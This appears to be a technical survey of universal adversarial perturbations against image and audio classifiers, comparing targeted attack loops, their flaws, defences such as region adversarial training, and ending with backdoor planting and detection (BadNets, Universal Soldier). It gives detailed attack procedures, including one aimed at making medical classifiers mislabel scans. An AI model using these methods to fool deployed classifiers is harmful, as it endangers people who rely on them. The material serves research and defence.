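Neither theorem determines which new label an image receives, and in practice the new labels are spread very unevenly across classes. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* shows this for GoogLeNet with a graph that has one node for each ImageNet class. An arrow runs from class i to class j if the perturbation gives most images of class i the label j. The graph splits into separate groups, and within each group nearly all the arrows lead to a single class. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call these classes dominant labels and suggest that they fill large regions of image space, which would make them easy to reach from most images.

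Ye, Cheng and Huang (2022), in *FG-UAP*, measured the effect on nine networks. Instead of using the 2017 loop, they adjusted one perturbation, with an l∞ cap of 10, to move the network's internal representation of each altered image away from that of the original. The last three networks in the table are vision transformers.

| Network | Fooling rate | Share of altered images given the most common label |
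|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 97.8% | 35.2% |
| GoogLeNet | 91.5% | 82.2% |
| VGG-16 | 98.5% | 93.3% |
| VGG-19 | 97.8% | 93.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 96.2% | 51.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 95.6% | 86.4% |
| DeiT-Ti | 92.5% | 78.1% |
| DeiT-S | 83.5% | 63.8% |
| DeiT-B | 85.6% | 79.3% |

Without the perturbation, each class would get about 0.1% of the images. With it, "brain coral" is the most common label for GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19. AlexNet's labels are more spread out, even though its fooling rate is among the highest.

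The effect also occurs in audio. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2020), in *Analysis of Dominant Classes in Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, used an audio version of the 2017 algorithm on a network that sorts recordings into twelve classes, most of them spoken commands. They call a class dominant if it receives at least a third of the misclassified inputs. In nine of ten runs, "left", "unknown" or both were dominant. They then stopped DeepFool from moving inputs towards "left", and "unknown" became the most common wrong label in nine of ten new runs. When they blocked both, the most common wrong label was "up" in seven runs, "right" in two and "go" in one. So several classes can become dominant, and blocking the usual ones shifts the errors to others.

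Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack*, tested the idea that dominant classes fill large regions of image space. Their universal perturbation for VGG-16 sent 90.1% of images to "brain coral". If that class filled most of image space, random noise should often lead there too. They added random noise strong enough to change 42.7% of the labels, but only 50 of the 50,000 images became "brain coral". They also computed perturbations from images of a single class. These worked almost as well as perturbations computed from all classes, but the dominant label changed with the class they chose, which is hard to explain if the dominant label depends only on the size of regions.

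The result of the noise test is strong evidence against the idea that dominant labels fill most of the volume of image space. The region of a dominant label could still be large, but only along the few directions that universal perturbations use. The noise test cannot rule this out, because random noise would almost never move an image far in those directions.

### The perturbation as signal and the image as noise

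The same team, Zhang, Benz and colleagues, had already offered another explanation in 2020. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, they asked whether the original image or the perturbation determines the network's output. They gave VGG-19 the image alone, the perturbation alone and the sum of the two, and recorded the scores for all 1,000 classes each time. They calculated the correlation between the scores for each part and the scores for the sum. A correlation of 1 means the two lists of scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

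They first tried the method on 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs added together. In 445 cases the sum received the label of one of the two photographs, and in 96% of these cases it was the photograph whose scores correlated more strongly with those of the sum. When they added moderate random noise to an image, the scores of the original and noisy images had a correlation of 0.91, so the image still determined the output.

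When Zhang, Benz and colleagues added a universal perturbation targeted at "sea lion" to an image, the network's scores for the sum followed the scores for the perturbation alone and had a correlation close to 0 with the scores for the image alone. They conclude that the perturbation carries features of a class and that the image acts as noise added to it, even though a person sees almost only the image. An untargeted universal perturbation also affected the scores more than the image did, but by a smaller margin. With a perturbation made for one image, the scores for the sum correlated more strongly with the image's scores than with the perturbation's. Such a perturbation seems to work only in combination with its own image.

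This view explains dominant labels, because a perturbation that contains the features of "brain coral" will make the network label most images "brain coral", whatever they show. In all nine of Ye and colleagues' networks, the dominant label was the one the network gave to the perturbation alone. Zhang, Benz and colleagues reported in 2021 that, in VGG-16, the first few layers respond to an altered image much as they do to the original, while the deeper layers respond much as they do to the perturbation.

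Two perturbations for VGG-16 failed to change the labels of mostly the same images. Of 50,000 images, one perturbation left 1,282 labels unchanged and the other left 1,307, with 1,028 images in common. About 34 would be expected by chance. These images tend to contain strong edges or repeated patterns, which may compete with the pattern in the perturbation.

### Universal and single-image perturbations compared

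Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) looked more closely at what these features are in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*. They made universal and single-image targeted perturbations in the same way, by small gradient steps within a cap, so the only difference was whether one perturbation had to work on many images. Their main network was a ResNet-18 that sorts ImageNet pictures into ten broad groups such as birds, trucks and fungi.

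When magnified, the universal perturbations show recognisable shapes, such as the head of a bird. Park and colleagues cut 64 random patches from a perturbation and tested each separately. The patches that most often produced the target label were also the most recognisable. Universal perturbations still had some effect when shifted across the picture, whereas single-image perturbations shifted by more than eight pixels succeeded only 10% of the time, the rate expected by chance with ten classes.

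One might expect such recognisable patterns to be more useful for telling classes apart, but the opposite is true. Park and colleagues gave each training image a random new label, added a perturbation targeted at that label, and trained a fresh network on the result. Only the perturbations connected these images with their labels. They then tested the network on ordinary pictures with correct labels:

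- With single-image perturbations, it reached 74.5% accuracy.
- With universal perturbations, it reached 23.2%, against 10% for guessing.

The accuracy fell as each perturbation was computed from more images, from 57.1% with two images to 34.3% with sixteen and 19.1% with 256. Universal perturbations also produced the target label on other networks less often than single-image perturbations did. So a universal perturbation carries features of its class, as Zhang, Benz and colleagues argue, but apparently only a small part of what a network uses to recognise that class.

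Park and colleagues also doubt that universal perturbations are as diverse as the small inner products between the five GoogLeNet perturbations suggest. The inner product may not be the right measure of similarity. When they generated several perturbations for the same target, the perturbations looked alike, and adding a penalty to make them more diverse mainly rearranged the same patterns. Two copies of a pattern in different places can have an inner product near zero and still affect the network the same way.

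### Where the explanations meet and part

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) connect the two explanations in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* They computed the most curved directions separately for each class and found that moving almost any image along a positively curved direction raises the score of that class. For example, adding a faint diamond pattern to a picture of a deer makes one CIFAR-10 network label it "frog". Directions with negative curvature push images out of the class, and flat directions have almost no effect. The networks also classify ordinary images largely by their components along these curved directions. A curved direction shared by many images is therefore also a feature of a class, at least in the networks they tested.

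Both explanations thus agree that one change can have nearly the same effect on very different images, and that this effect comes from what the network learned in order to classify. They differ in several of their predictions:

- **The perturbation alone.** If it carries the features of a class, the network should assign it that class even without an image. The curvature theorem concerns only boundaries near natural images and makes no prediction here. Ye and colleagues' results support the feature explanation, though they come from a newer method than the 2017 loop.
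- **Reversing the sign.** A positively curved boundary bends towards the image on both sides, so −v should work about as well as v. A feature has no obvious reason to survive when its light and dark areas are swapped. Jetley and colleagues found that moving in either direction along the most curved directions raised the score of the same class, which favours curvature.
- **Random mixtures.** The curvature theorem predicts that a random vector from the right subspace will do, and the LeNet test bears this out. Nothing in the feature explanation suggests that random mixtures of features would work so well.
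- **The images used.** If images are only noise, unrelated photographs should serve as well as the network's own training data. Zhang, Benz and colleagues built a targeted attack on this idea, and it worked nearly as well, but white images and pure noise worked less well, so the background still has to resemble natural images to some degree.

The explanations also imply different remedies. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues propose suppressing the shared curved directions during training. Jetley and colleagues warn that this would reduce accuracy, because the network relies on those directions. As a rough test, they removed fine detail from ImageNet pictures by shrinking them to 100 × 100 pixels and enlarging them again before passing them to AlexNet. The fooling rate of existing DeepFool perturbations fell from 100% to 41.7%, but accuracy on clean images also fell, from 57.8% to 48.1%. Perturbations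 ten times larger were still hard to see and raised the fooling rate to 88.3%.

Ye and colleagues (2025) explain dominant labels by neural collapse, the tendency of a network's internal descriptions of images from the same class to bunch together late in training. Experiments by Çağatan and colleagues (2025) suggest that the weakness doesn't require training with labels, since networks that had learned their features from unlabelled images were often just as vulnerable. Neural collapse could still be the explanation, because theoretical work predicts similar bunching under contrastive training, which many label-free methods use. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues (a different team from Zhang and Benz's) reran the 2017 method, the perturbations transferred less well between networks, which limits how much curvature all networks can have in common.

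## The Hirano and Takemoto version: gradient steps towards one chosen class

The 2017 loop often sends most images to a single class, but the attacker cannot choose which one. In *Simple iterative method for generating targeted universal adversarial perturbations*, Hirano and Takemoto (2019) changed the loop so that the attacker picks the class t in advance. One use they had in mind was an attack that makes a medical classifier label any scan "diseased". The 2020 journal version has the same algorithm and results.

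Hirano and Takemoto discuss two earlier targeted universal attacks and see a drawback in each. Hayes and Danezis trained a second network to generate the perturbation, which takes a lot of computation. Brown and colleagues placed a small patch in the picture that anyone looking at the picture would notice.

### Changes to the loop

The new version still builds v one image at a time and projects it back whenever it exceeds the cap ξ. It runs as follows:

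1. Set v to zero.
2. Take the next image x from X, in random order, and compute the label of x + v.
3. If the label is t, leave v as it is and go on to the next image.
4. If it is any other label, compute one gradient step s that starts at x + v and raises the probability of t.
5. Compute the label of x + v + s. If it is t, add s to v and project the result. Otherwise, discard s and leave v as it was.
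6. After the last image, measure the targeted success rate on X. Stop if it is 100% or if the loop has made its maximum number of passes. Otherwise, go through X again.

The test in step 3 is stricter than in the 2017 loop, which skips an image as soon as v has changed its label. If the target is "ship" and v has changed the label of a cat image to "dog", the 2017 loop would skip the image, but this one computes another step for it. Images that the network labels t without any perturbation count as successes from the start. If v later changes the label of one of them, the loop treats it like any other image.

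The step s depends on the norm. For the l∞ norm it is the targeted fast gradient sign step, and for the l2 norm it is the gradient rescaled to a fixed length:

- l∞ norm: s = −ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x + v, t))
- l2 norm: s = −ε · ∇ₓJ(x + v, t) / ‖∇ₓJ(x + v, t)‖₂

The size of each step is ε, and the size of the whole perturbation is at most ξ. Hirano and Takemoto used the l2 norm in all their experiments.

The l2 step s often points in roughly the same direction as a DeepFool step towards t. The usual loss J is minus the logarithm of t's probability, so its downhill direction is the gradient of t's score minus the average of all the scores' gradients, weighted by the class probabilities. If the network is almost certain of its current label c, this average is nearly the gradient of c's score, so s points nearly along d_t, the weight difference from the DeepFool derivation. But DeepFool calculates how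 far the image has to move, whereas s always has length ε.

Hirano, Koga and Takemoto (2020), in *Vulnerability of deep neural networks for detecting COVID-19 cases from chest X-ray*, say they dropped DeepFool because it takes more computation and produces only untargeted changes. DeepFool as published is untargeted, but its formula for the distance to a boundary works for any class, so one could also apply it to the chosen class t alone.

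### Why the loop checks every step

DeepFool repeats its step until the label changes, so each addition to v fools the network on the current image, at least before projection. A single gradient step of fixed length may stop short of t or move the image into a third class. Hirano and Takemoto point out this problem, and the check in step 5 compensates for it. Without the check, v could reach its cap through steps that had not moved any image into t.

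The three-class classifier from the run on three images also shows a drawback of the check. Its scores are A = 0, B = x₁ − 1 and C = x₂ − 3, and X contains (0, 0), (0.2, 0.5) and (−0.5, 1). Let the target be C, which the untargeted run never reached. The three images are 3, 2.5 and 2 units from the boundary with C, measured along x₂. The gradient step points almost straight along x₂. We ignore its slight tilt away from B and leave out the cap.

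- **ε = 1.** Every step stops short of C, so the loop discards all three. In the next pass v is still zero and the same thing happens again. The loop makes no progress, however many passes it runs.
- **ε = 2.2.** The loop discards the steps for the first two images, but the third lands in C, and v becomes (0, 2.2). In the next pass (0, 0) is only 0.8 short of the boundary, so its step also succeeds and v becomes (0, 4.4). All three images now have the label C, and the loop stops.

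A vector slightly longer than (0, 3) would have been enough, so the second run ends with a perturbation almost 50% longer than necessary. The loop can get stuck at zero if the step is too short, but a long step uses more of the cap than it needs to.

Therefore, only images that are within one step of t when the loop reaches them change v. At the start, these are images that the network already comes close to labelling t. Each accepted step may bring other images within one step of t, and they then change v too. An image that stays far from t adds nothing to v, but it still counts against the success rate. In the 2017 loop, by contrast, every image for which v does not yet fool the network contributes a step, however long that step has to be.

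The check comes before the projection, so once v has reached the cap, an image can pass the check and then stop being classified as t when the projection shortens v.

The published algorithm computes the new v by subtracting x from the altered image, which gives v + s if the altered image has not been clipped. But Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018) say in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, which describes the software library Hirano and Takemoto built their program on, that they often clip altered images to the valid pixel range. With clipping, the subtraction would carry one image's pixel limits over into v, which is the problem Jin and colleagues describe.

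### The units of the step size

Hirano and Takemoto set ε to 0.006 for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for ImageNet, but do not say which pixel scale these values use. Their caps are clearly on the scale of 0 to 255, because they give the average l2 norm of an image as 7,381 for CIFAR-10 and 50,135 for ImageNet. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, the norm could not exceed about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image or 388 for a 224 × 224 ImageNet image.

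The CIFAR-10 step cannot be on the same scale as the caps. The loop made at most 10 passes over 10,000 images, so it took at most 100,000 steps. Even if every step had succeeded and pointed in the same direction, steps of length 0.006 would have added up to only 600. A perturbation at 10% of the average image norm has a length of 738, and the paper reports results for larger ones.

The step size probably applies to rescaled pixels. If they ran from 0 to 1, a step of 0.006 would correspond to about 1.5 on the scale of 0 to 255, and v could reach 369, or 5% of the average norm, in about 240 well-aligned steps. The COVID-19 study has the same mismatch. Its steps of 0.001, over 15 passes and 13,569 images, add up to at most 204, which is below its smallest l2 cap of 326.

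For ImageNet, the same calculation doesn't show which pixel scale the step size uses, because 200,000 steps of 0.5 add up to 100,000, far above either cap. On a scale of 0 to 255, a step of 0.5 would be tiny compared with the 95 to 135 units that DeepFool needed on average to reach the nearest boundary for GoogLeNet and CaffeNet. On a scale of 0 to 1, the same step would equal about 128 of those units, which is close to the DeepFool distances. One chosen class out of 1,000 is usually further away than the nearest class, so the loop probably discards most of its early steps on either scale.

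If the original pixel values ran from 0 to 1, a program that reuses ε = 0.006 with values from 0 to 255 takes steps 255 times too short and may never accept any of them.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Hirano and Takemoto attacked two CIFAR-10 networks, VGG-20 and ResNet-20, which label 91.1% and 91.3% of clean test images correctly. Their sample was 10,000 training images, 1,000 from each class, and they measured success on all 10,000 test images. They ran the attack with each of the ten classes as the target.

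The targeted success rate rose steeply as the norm of v grew from 2% to 6% of the average image norm. It was above 80% at a norm of 5% and close to 100% above 10%. About a tenth of the test images already belong to the target class t, so a success rate of 80% means that v moved roughly 78% of the other images into t. The success rates on the sample and test images were almost the same. Random vectors of the same norm had much lower success rates.

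At 5% of the average norm, v changes each pixel value by about 7 out of 255 if the change is spread evenly. Hirano and Takemoto describe these perturbations as almost imperceptible.

### Results on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Hirano and Takemoto divided the 50,000 validation images into a sample of 40,000 (40 per class) and a test set of 10,000 (10 per class). The loop made at most five passes. They attacked VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, capping the perturbation's l2 norm at 3,000 and 4,000, about 6% and 8% of the average image norm. The target classes were "golf ball", "broccoli" and "stone wall".

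They took these three targets from Hayes and Danezis, who had drawn them at random from 1,000 classes. So Hayes and Danezis had evidently run their method on ImageNet, which is hard to reconcile with the journal version's claim that the method takes too much computation for datasets of that size. Neither version of the paper compares the running times of the two methods.

The targeted success rates for ResNet-50 were:

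| Target | Sample, 6% | Test images, 6% | Sample, 8% | Test images, 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golf ball | 66.8% | 66.5% | 90.3% | 89.8% |
| Broccoli | 46.4% | 46.6% | 74.6% | 73.9% |
| Stone wall | 74.7% | 74.4% | 92.0% | 91.3% |

Random vectors of the same length put fewer than 1% of images into the target class in every case. The success rates on the sample and the test images differ by at most 0.7 percentage points, so v works almost as well on new images as on those used to compute it. This is less surprising given the sample of 40,000 images, and Hirano and Takemoto did not try smaller samples on ImageNet.

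No run reached 100% on the sample, so every run must have stopped at the limit of five passes. More passes might have raised the rates, particularly for "broccoli", and the best perturbation within the cap could do better than the ones these runs found.

Success rates were lower on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of similar relative size. Hirano and Takemoto attribute this to the number of classes, since t must outscore 999 other classes instead of nine. That is plausible, but the two experiments also differ in image size, networks, step size and number of passes. Hirano and Takemoto also suggest that a sample of training images might have worked better than validation images, but they did not test this.

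The perturbations were again almost imperceptible on most pictures but partly visible on whitish ones, such as a photograph of a trimaran. Large pale areas have little detail to hide a faint pattern.

### Why some targets are easier than others

The gap between "stone wall" and "broccoli" on ResNet-50 is 28 percentage points at the smaller cap, much too large to be chance with 10,000 test images. The paper reports the difference but doesn't explain it. How easy a target is also depends on the network. "Golf ball" was the easiest of the three on both VGG networks, where every success rate was lower than on ResNet-50. Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, also found that success varied with both the target and the network.

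A class that is a dominant label for untargeted perturbations may also be an easy target. In the COVID-19 study, two networks sort chest X-rays into "normal", "pneumonia" and "COVID-19". Untargeted universal perturbations made the networks label most images "COVID-19", even though only 152 of the 13,569 training images belonged to that class. "COVID-19" was also the easiest target on the larger network, where an l2 perturbation of 1% of the average image norm gave 95.2% of test images that label, compared with 71.4% when the target was "normal" and 66.2% when it was "pneumonia". The perturbations' effects differed even more than these rates suggest, because random vectors of the same size already gave 44.2% of test images the label "normal" and 39.0% the label "pneumonia", but only 16.9% the label "COVID-19". Hirano and Takemoto did not check whether dominant labels are also easy targets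 on ImageNet.

Surface texture could also matter. Golf balls and stone walls have regular patterns that a faint perturbation can repeat across the whole picture. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) report a possible example in the supplement to their study of images and perturbations. They computed a perturbation aimed at "sea lion" using random noise in place of photographs, but the network gave it the highest score for "zebra", perhaps because the perturbation contained a stripe-like pattern. Hirano and Takemoto's three targets are too few to test this idea.

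Hirano and Takemoto remark that their perturbations seem to show the shapes of objects from the target class, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They judged this only by eye, from perturbations magnified to the full brightness range. But it agrees with Park and colleagues, who found that the most recognisable patches of a universal perturbation also produced the target label most often.

The loop is likely to produce such shapes because of how it builds v. Each accepted step raises the probability of t for one image. Part of the step is specific to that image, and part is common to many images. As the loop adds up many steps, the common parts accumulate and the image-specific parts largely cancel.

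### The version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

Hirano and Takemoto wrote their program by modifying the untargeted universal attack in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source Python library of attacks and defences that IBM researchers released in 2018. The library has included their method since version 1.4, and its *art.attacks.evasion* documentation lists the method as TargetedUniversalPerturbation.

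The toolbox's default settings differ from those in the paper. By default, it uses the l∞ norm with a cap of 10, allows up to 20 passes, and stops once the targeted success rate exceeds 80%. To repeat the published experiments, a user has to change all of these.

Users of the toolbox can also replace the gradient step with SimBA, an attack that needs only the network's output probabilities. The loop can accept steps from either source because the check in step 5 depends only on the resulting label. An attacker without access to the gradients can therefore run the same loop, although the published results do not show how well this works.

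The "eps" parameter is easy to confuse with the step size. It sets the cap on v, which this report writes as ξ, while the size of a single step is set in a separate group of settings for the gradient attack. If the user leaves that group empty, the toolbox applies the attack's own defaults. The library accepts images with pixel values from 0 to 255 or from 0 to 1. On the 0-to-1 scale, the default cap of 10 has no effect, because no pixel value can change by more than 1 and still be valid.

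## The Wang version: smallest steps into the target class

Hirano and Takemoto's loop discards every gradient step that fails to move the image into the target class t, so an image far from t may never contribute to v. In *Improving adversarial robustness of deep neural networks by using semantic information* (2020, revised 2021), Lina Wang and colleagues drop the fixed step length. For each image not yet in t, an optimiser searches for the smallest change that puts it there, however large that change has to be. They wanted the perturbations mainly for defence, by training a network on images that carry them.

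### The loop

1. Set v to zero.
2. Measure the targeted success rate of v on X. Stop if it has reached 1 − δ.
3. Shuffle X and go through its images one at a time.
4. If the label of x + v is already t, go on to the next image.
5. Otherwise, find the change Δv with the smallest l∞ norm for which x + v + Δv has the label t, and add it to v.
6. If the position of this image in the pass is a multiple of k, project v back to the cap ξ.
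7. After the last image, return to step 2.

The sample X leaves out images that the network labels t without any perturbation, so the success rate on X starts at zero rather than at about a tenth.

Wang and colleagues suggest using an existing method for step 5, such as Carlini and Wagner's. Carlini and Wagner's l∞ attack penalises only the pixel changes that exceed a limit, and lowers the limit by a tenth each time all the changes stay below it. The attack takes many gradient computations per image, compared with one for Hirano and Takemoto's step.

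If the scores are weighted sums of the pixel values, the smallest l∞ change has a formula. Let g be the present label's score minus the score of t, and let d be the weights of t minus those of the present label, as in the DeepFool derivation. A change r moves the image to the boundary with t when d · r = g. If no pixel value may change by more than s, d · r is largest when every value changes by exactly s, with the sign of its entry in d. The smallest s that suffices is therefore g divided by the sum of the absolute values in d, provided that t then also outscores every other class.

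Suppose the gap is 3 and d is (0.2, −0.1, 0.5, −0.2). The absolute values add up to 1, so the smallest l∞ change is (3, −3, 3, −3). DeepFool's formula would give about (1.8, −0.9, 4.4, −1.8), which has a smaller l2 norm (5.1 against 6) but a larger l∞ norm (4.4 against 3). The 2017 loop takes DeepFool-style steps even under an l∞ cap, so it can reach the cap sooner than necessary.

For the classifier with scores A = 0, B = x₁ − 1 and C = x₂ − 3, and with C as the target, Hirano and Takemoto's loop either made no progress or ended at (0, 4.4), depending on its step size. If the Wang loop starts with the image (0, 0) and its optimiser doesn't change x₁, v becomes (0, 3) plus a tiny margin. This v also gives the other two images the label C, so the loop stops.

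### What happens between projections

Both earlier loops project v after every update. The Wang loop lets v exceed the cap for up to k images, or longer if the image at a projection position already has the label t. The loop skips such an image before step 5, so it also skips the projection in step 6.

The loop also does not project v after the last image, before it measures the success rate, so it can stop with a perturbation larger than the cap. Suppose a classifier of a single pixel value gives the label t to any value of 10 or more. Let X contain the values 0, 4 and 7, in that order, with a cap of 6 and k = 3. The first image needs a change of 10, so v becomes 10. This moves the other two images to 14 and 17, which are already in t, so the loop skips them. With k = 3, it could have projected only at the third image, which it skipped. The success rate is 100%, so the loop stops with v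 at 10, above the cap of 6. A perturbation of 6 would have put only two of the three images in t.

The published algorithm thus doesn't guarantee that the final v respects the cap. Projecting v once more at the end of each pass, before measuring success, fixes this and adds almost no time, since the projection is only clipping.

In the paper's main experiments, Wang and colleagues set k to the number of images in X. If the positions start at 1, the loop can project only at the last image, and only if that image is not yet in t. If they start at 0, as the algorithm's exception for position 0 suggests, the loop never projects.

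Wang and colleagues' code probably did project. Success rose when they raised the cap from 0.08 to 0.15, which could not happen if the cap had no effect. They also deliberately turned off projection in one experiment, and 3,000 CIFAR-10 images then gave an average success rate of 99.79%. With projection and k = 3,000, the same number of images gave 92.66% for the one target they tried. The most likely explanation is that their code clips v at the end of the pass, a step missing from the published algorithm. They don't report the norms of the finished perturbations, so some of the published success rates may still come from perturbations above the cap.

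### The effect of k

That test used 3,000 sample images and the target class "frog", drawn at random from the ten CIFAR-10 classes. With k = 100, the classifier assigned the label "frog" to 97.61% of perturbed validation images that the loop had not used. With k = 3,000, the figure fell to 92.66%, but the computation took just over half as long.

The time saved comes from calling the optimiser less often, not from skipping the clipping itself. Once v exceeds the cap, it already puts most images in t, and the loop skips them. Each projection shrinks v, so some images drop out of t and the optimiser has to work on them again.

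This also explains the lower success rate. With k = 100, the loop can repair the damage from one projection while it processes the following images. With k = 3,000, v grows freely for the whole pass, and one large clip comes at the end. Wang and colleagues say they could choose settings for which one pass was enough, which would leave no later images to repair the damage. They conclude that a large k is acceptable unless the attacker needs an extremely high success rate.

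### Results on ten small networks

Wang and colleagues trained five small networks on CIFAR-10 and five on MNIST, which contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels. Networks for the same dataset differed only in their design or starting weights. The MNIST networks labelled 99.3% to 99.4% of clean images correctly, and the CIFAR-10 networks 73% to 78%.

For each network and each of the ten targets, they computed v from 10,000 training images and tested it on 5,000 others. Success rates were high throughout and similar on both sets. The cap was 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.8 for MNIST. The MNIST cap is four fifths of the way from black to white, so that result is little evidence about faint perturbations.

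They also compared the method with the targeted fast gradient sign method on CIFAR-10, using 100 images for each pair of original and target classes. The two methods changed labels about equally often, but the fast gradient sign method rarely produced the chosen label. It succeeded mostly on a few vulnerable pairs of classes, while the universal perturbations succeeded almost evenly across pairs. The comparison slightly favors the new method, because the fast gradient sign method takes a single step and an iterative version would have been a stronger baseline.

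To measure transfer, Wang and colleagues added the perturbations computed for one network to the inputs of the other four. The average targeted success rate was about 42% on CIFAR-10 and 63% on MNIST. The best pair of networks reached 63.0% on CIFAR-10 and 81.0% on MNIST, and the worst 25.6% and 35.8%. Averaging the CIFAR-10 results for each network gives:

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | Success of its perturbations on the other four | Success of the other four's perturbations on it |
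|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | 77.7% | 47.2% | 45.2% |
| Alternate 0 | 78.0% | 38.9% | 52.5% |
| Alternate 1 | 73.6% | 46.0% | 28.1% |
| Alternate 2 | 73.1% | 36.0% | 38.7% |
| Alternate 3 | 75.5% | 41.5% | 45.0% |

Transfer seems to depend more on the network under attack than on the one used to compute v, since the last column varies more than the one before it. The other networks' perturbations work least well on Alternate 1, yet perturbations computed on Alternate 1 transfer nearly as well as those computed on the primary network. On MNIST, too, the averages vary more by the network under attack (42% to 76%) than by the network used to compute v (59% to 70%).

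Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows nothing about the network's design or weights and can only query it and obtain some of its training data. An optimiser like Carlini and Wagner's needs gradients, so this attacker would have to compute v on a substitute network. The transfer rates are therefore the relevant ones for this attacker. Even these may overstate the attacker's success, because the networks for each dataset were apparently all trained on the same images.

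### Do the perturbations look like the target?

Wang and colleagues claim that their perturbations contain semantic information about the target class, meaning patterns that a person would associate with that class. They magnified the CIFAR-10 perturbation for each target, set it beside two training images of that class, and drew matching coloured boxes around parts that seemed to show the same thing.

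They also tried to measure the resemblance. For each class they took 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images and ran the Canny detector, a standard program that marks the pixels where brightness changes sharply. They then computed the cosine similarity between the marked edges and the perturbation, and did the same for four other kinds of perturbation, including those of the 2017 algorithm. For all ten classes, the average for their method was closest to 1.

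This ranking fits the claim, but several features of the measure make it weak evidence:

- Wang and colleagues compared each perturbation only with edges from its own target class. If the "frog" perturbation resembled the edges of ships just as closely, the score would say nothing about frogs. Scoring every perturbation against every class would have settled this.
- A pattern with no shape at all can score well. If edges cover a fifth of the picture, a perturbation that brightens every pixel equally has a cosine similarity of √0.2, or about 0.45, with the edge map.
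- The measure compares pixels at fixed positions, so a clear outline of a frog scores badly if the frogs in the photographs sit elsewhere in the frame.
- An edge map records where an edge is but not which side of it is lighter. A perturbation that follows an outline with bright and dark lines side by side could score close to zero.

Better evidence for the same idea comes from tests that use the network's own response, such as the patch test by Park and colleagues and the score comparisons by Zhang, Benz and colleagues.

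Wang and colleagues go further and describe the perturbations as information that the network has not yet learned. This is hard to reconcile with how the loop works. The optimiser finds patterns that raise the network's score for t, so the network must already associate them with t, but it has not learned to disregard a faint frog pattern when the rest of the picture shows a truck.

### Region adversarial training

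Adversarial training adds perturbed images, with their correct labels, to a network's training data. It usually covers all classes alike. Wang and colleagues' version, region adversarial training, protects one class t at a time, in these steps:

1. Compute a universal perturbation v that targets t on the original network.
2. Separate the training images that the network labels t from all the others.
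3. Add v to half of the others and keep their correct labels.
4. Train the network on the perturbed half together with all the remaining clean images.

They describe their experiments as adding v to all the images outside t, not to half of them. For each dataset, they retrained the primary network for 50 passes through the data, separately for each of the ten targets.

Before retraining, the CIFAR-10 network correctly labelled an average of 10.34% of the perturbed test images, and less than 31% for every target. After retraining, it correctly labelled more than 72% for every target. On MNIST, average accuracy was 3.09% before retraining, and accuracy was above 98% for every target afterwards.

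The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on clean images was only 77.74% to begin with, so retraining recovered most of the accuracy lost to the attack. But this network is weak compared with the two that Hirano and Takemoto attacked, which were right on 91% of clean images. Wang and colleagues left out data augmentation, the usual practice of training on shifted or mirrored copies, to keep their networks comparable with earlier work. The results don't show how well the defence would work on a stronger network, or how much it lowers accuracy on clean images.

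The larger problem is that they used the same perturbations for training and testing. A network can learn to ignore one fixed pattern without becoming harder to attack with a new one. *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* (2021) gives this as the reason to expect limited gains from training on a fixed universal perturbation. Ordinary adversarial training computes new perturbations as the network changes. A fair test would run the Wang loop again on the retrained network, but the Wang paper reports no such run.

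Retraining also raised accuracy against four other attacks, including the 2017 algorithm and Carlini and Wagner's. For two of the four, Wang and colleagues altered each image until it fooled the network, so accuracy on these images was zero before retraining. Attacking the retrained network the same way would bring accuracy back to zero if the attack succeeded on every image. The improvement must therefore come from testing on images made to fool the old network, which often lose their effect when the weights change.

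Region adversarial training protected much better against universal perturbations than adversarial training on fast gradient sign images did, though the two gave nearly equal protection against the fast gradient sign method.

No other team seems to have published a test of region adversarial training. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025) point out in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* that any defence that computes perturbations in advance for each target class is hard to apply to ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Wang and colleagues left training against several targets at once to future work.

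Sun and colleagues defend against universal perturbations without computing any. They found that such a perturbation concentrates the activity in a network's deep layers on a few neurons. Their defence alters clean images to produce a similar concentration and trains the network to label them correctly. On a CIFAR-10 network with 93% clean accuracy, it cut the targeted success rate from 93.3% to 3.1% and raised accuracy on perturbed images from 15.4% to 86.0%, but lowered clean accuracy by about three points.

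## The Universal Soldier version: finding backdoors with all-to-one perturbations

Defenders can also use targeted universal perturbations to look for backdoors, behaviours planted during training that make a network output a set class whenever a trigger pattern is present. Someone who downloads a trained network can't tell from its accuracy whether it has one. In *Universal Soldier* (2023), Xiaoyun Xu and colleagues reasoned that a backdoored network should be unusually easy to push into the backdoor's class, and they adapted the 2017 algorithm to search for that class.

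### How a planted trigger creates a short route

The standard example of a backdoor attack is BadNets, by Gu and colleagues. The attacker picks a target class and a trigger, such as a small white square, then stamps the trigger on some of the training images and relabels them as the target class. A network trained on the mixture learns the normal task and also learns to classify images with the trigger as the target class.

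*Neural Cleanse*, a 2019 paper by Bolun Wang, Yao and colleagues, reproduced this attack on four tasks. The square trigger covered about 1% of the image, and stamped images made up 10% to 20% of the training data. On a traffic-sign network, the trigger sent 97.4% of test images to the target class. The network classified 96.5% of clean images correctly, compared with 96.8% for a network trained without the attack, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the backdoor.

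A trigger, like a universal perturbation, works on almost any image. But someone has to plant a trigger, and it need not be faint, since it can completely overwrite a few pixels.

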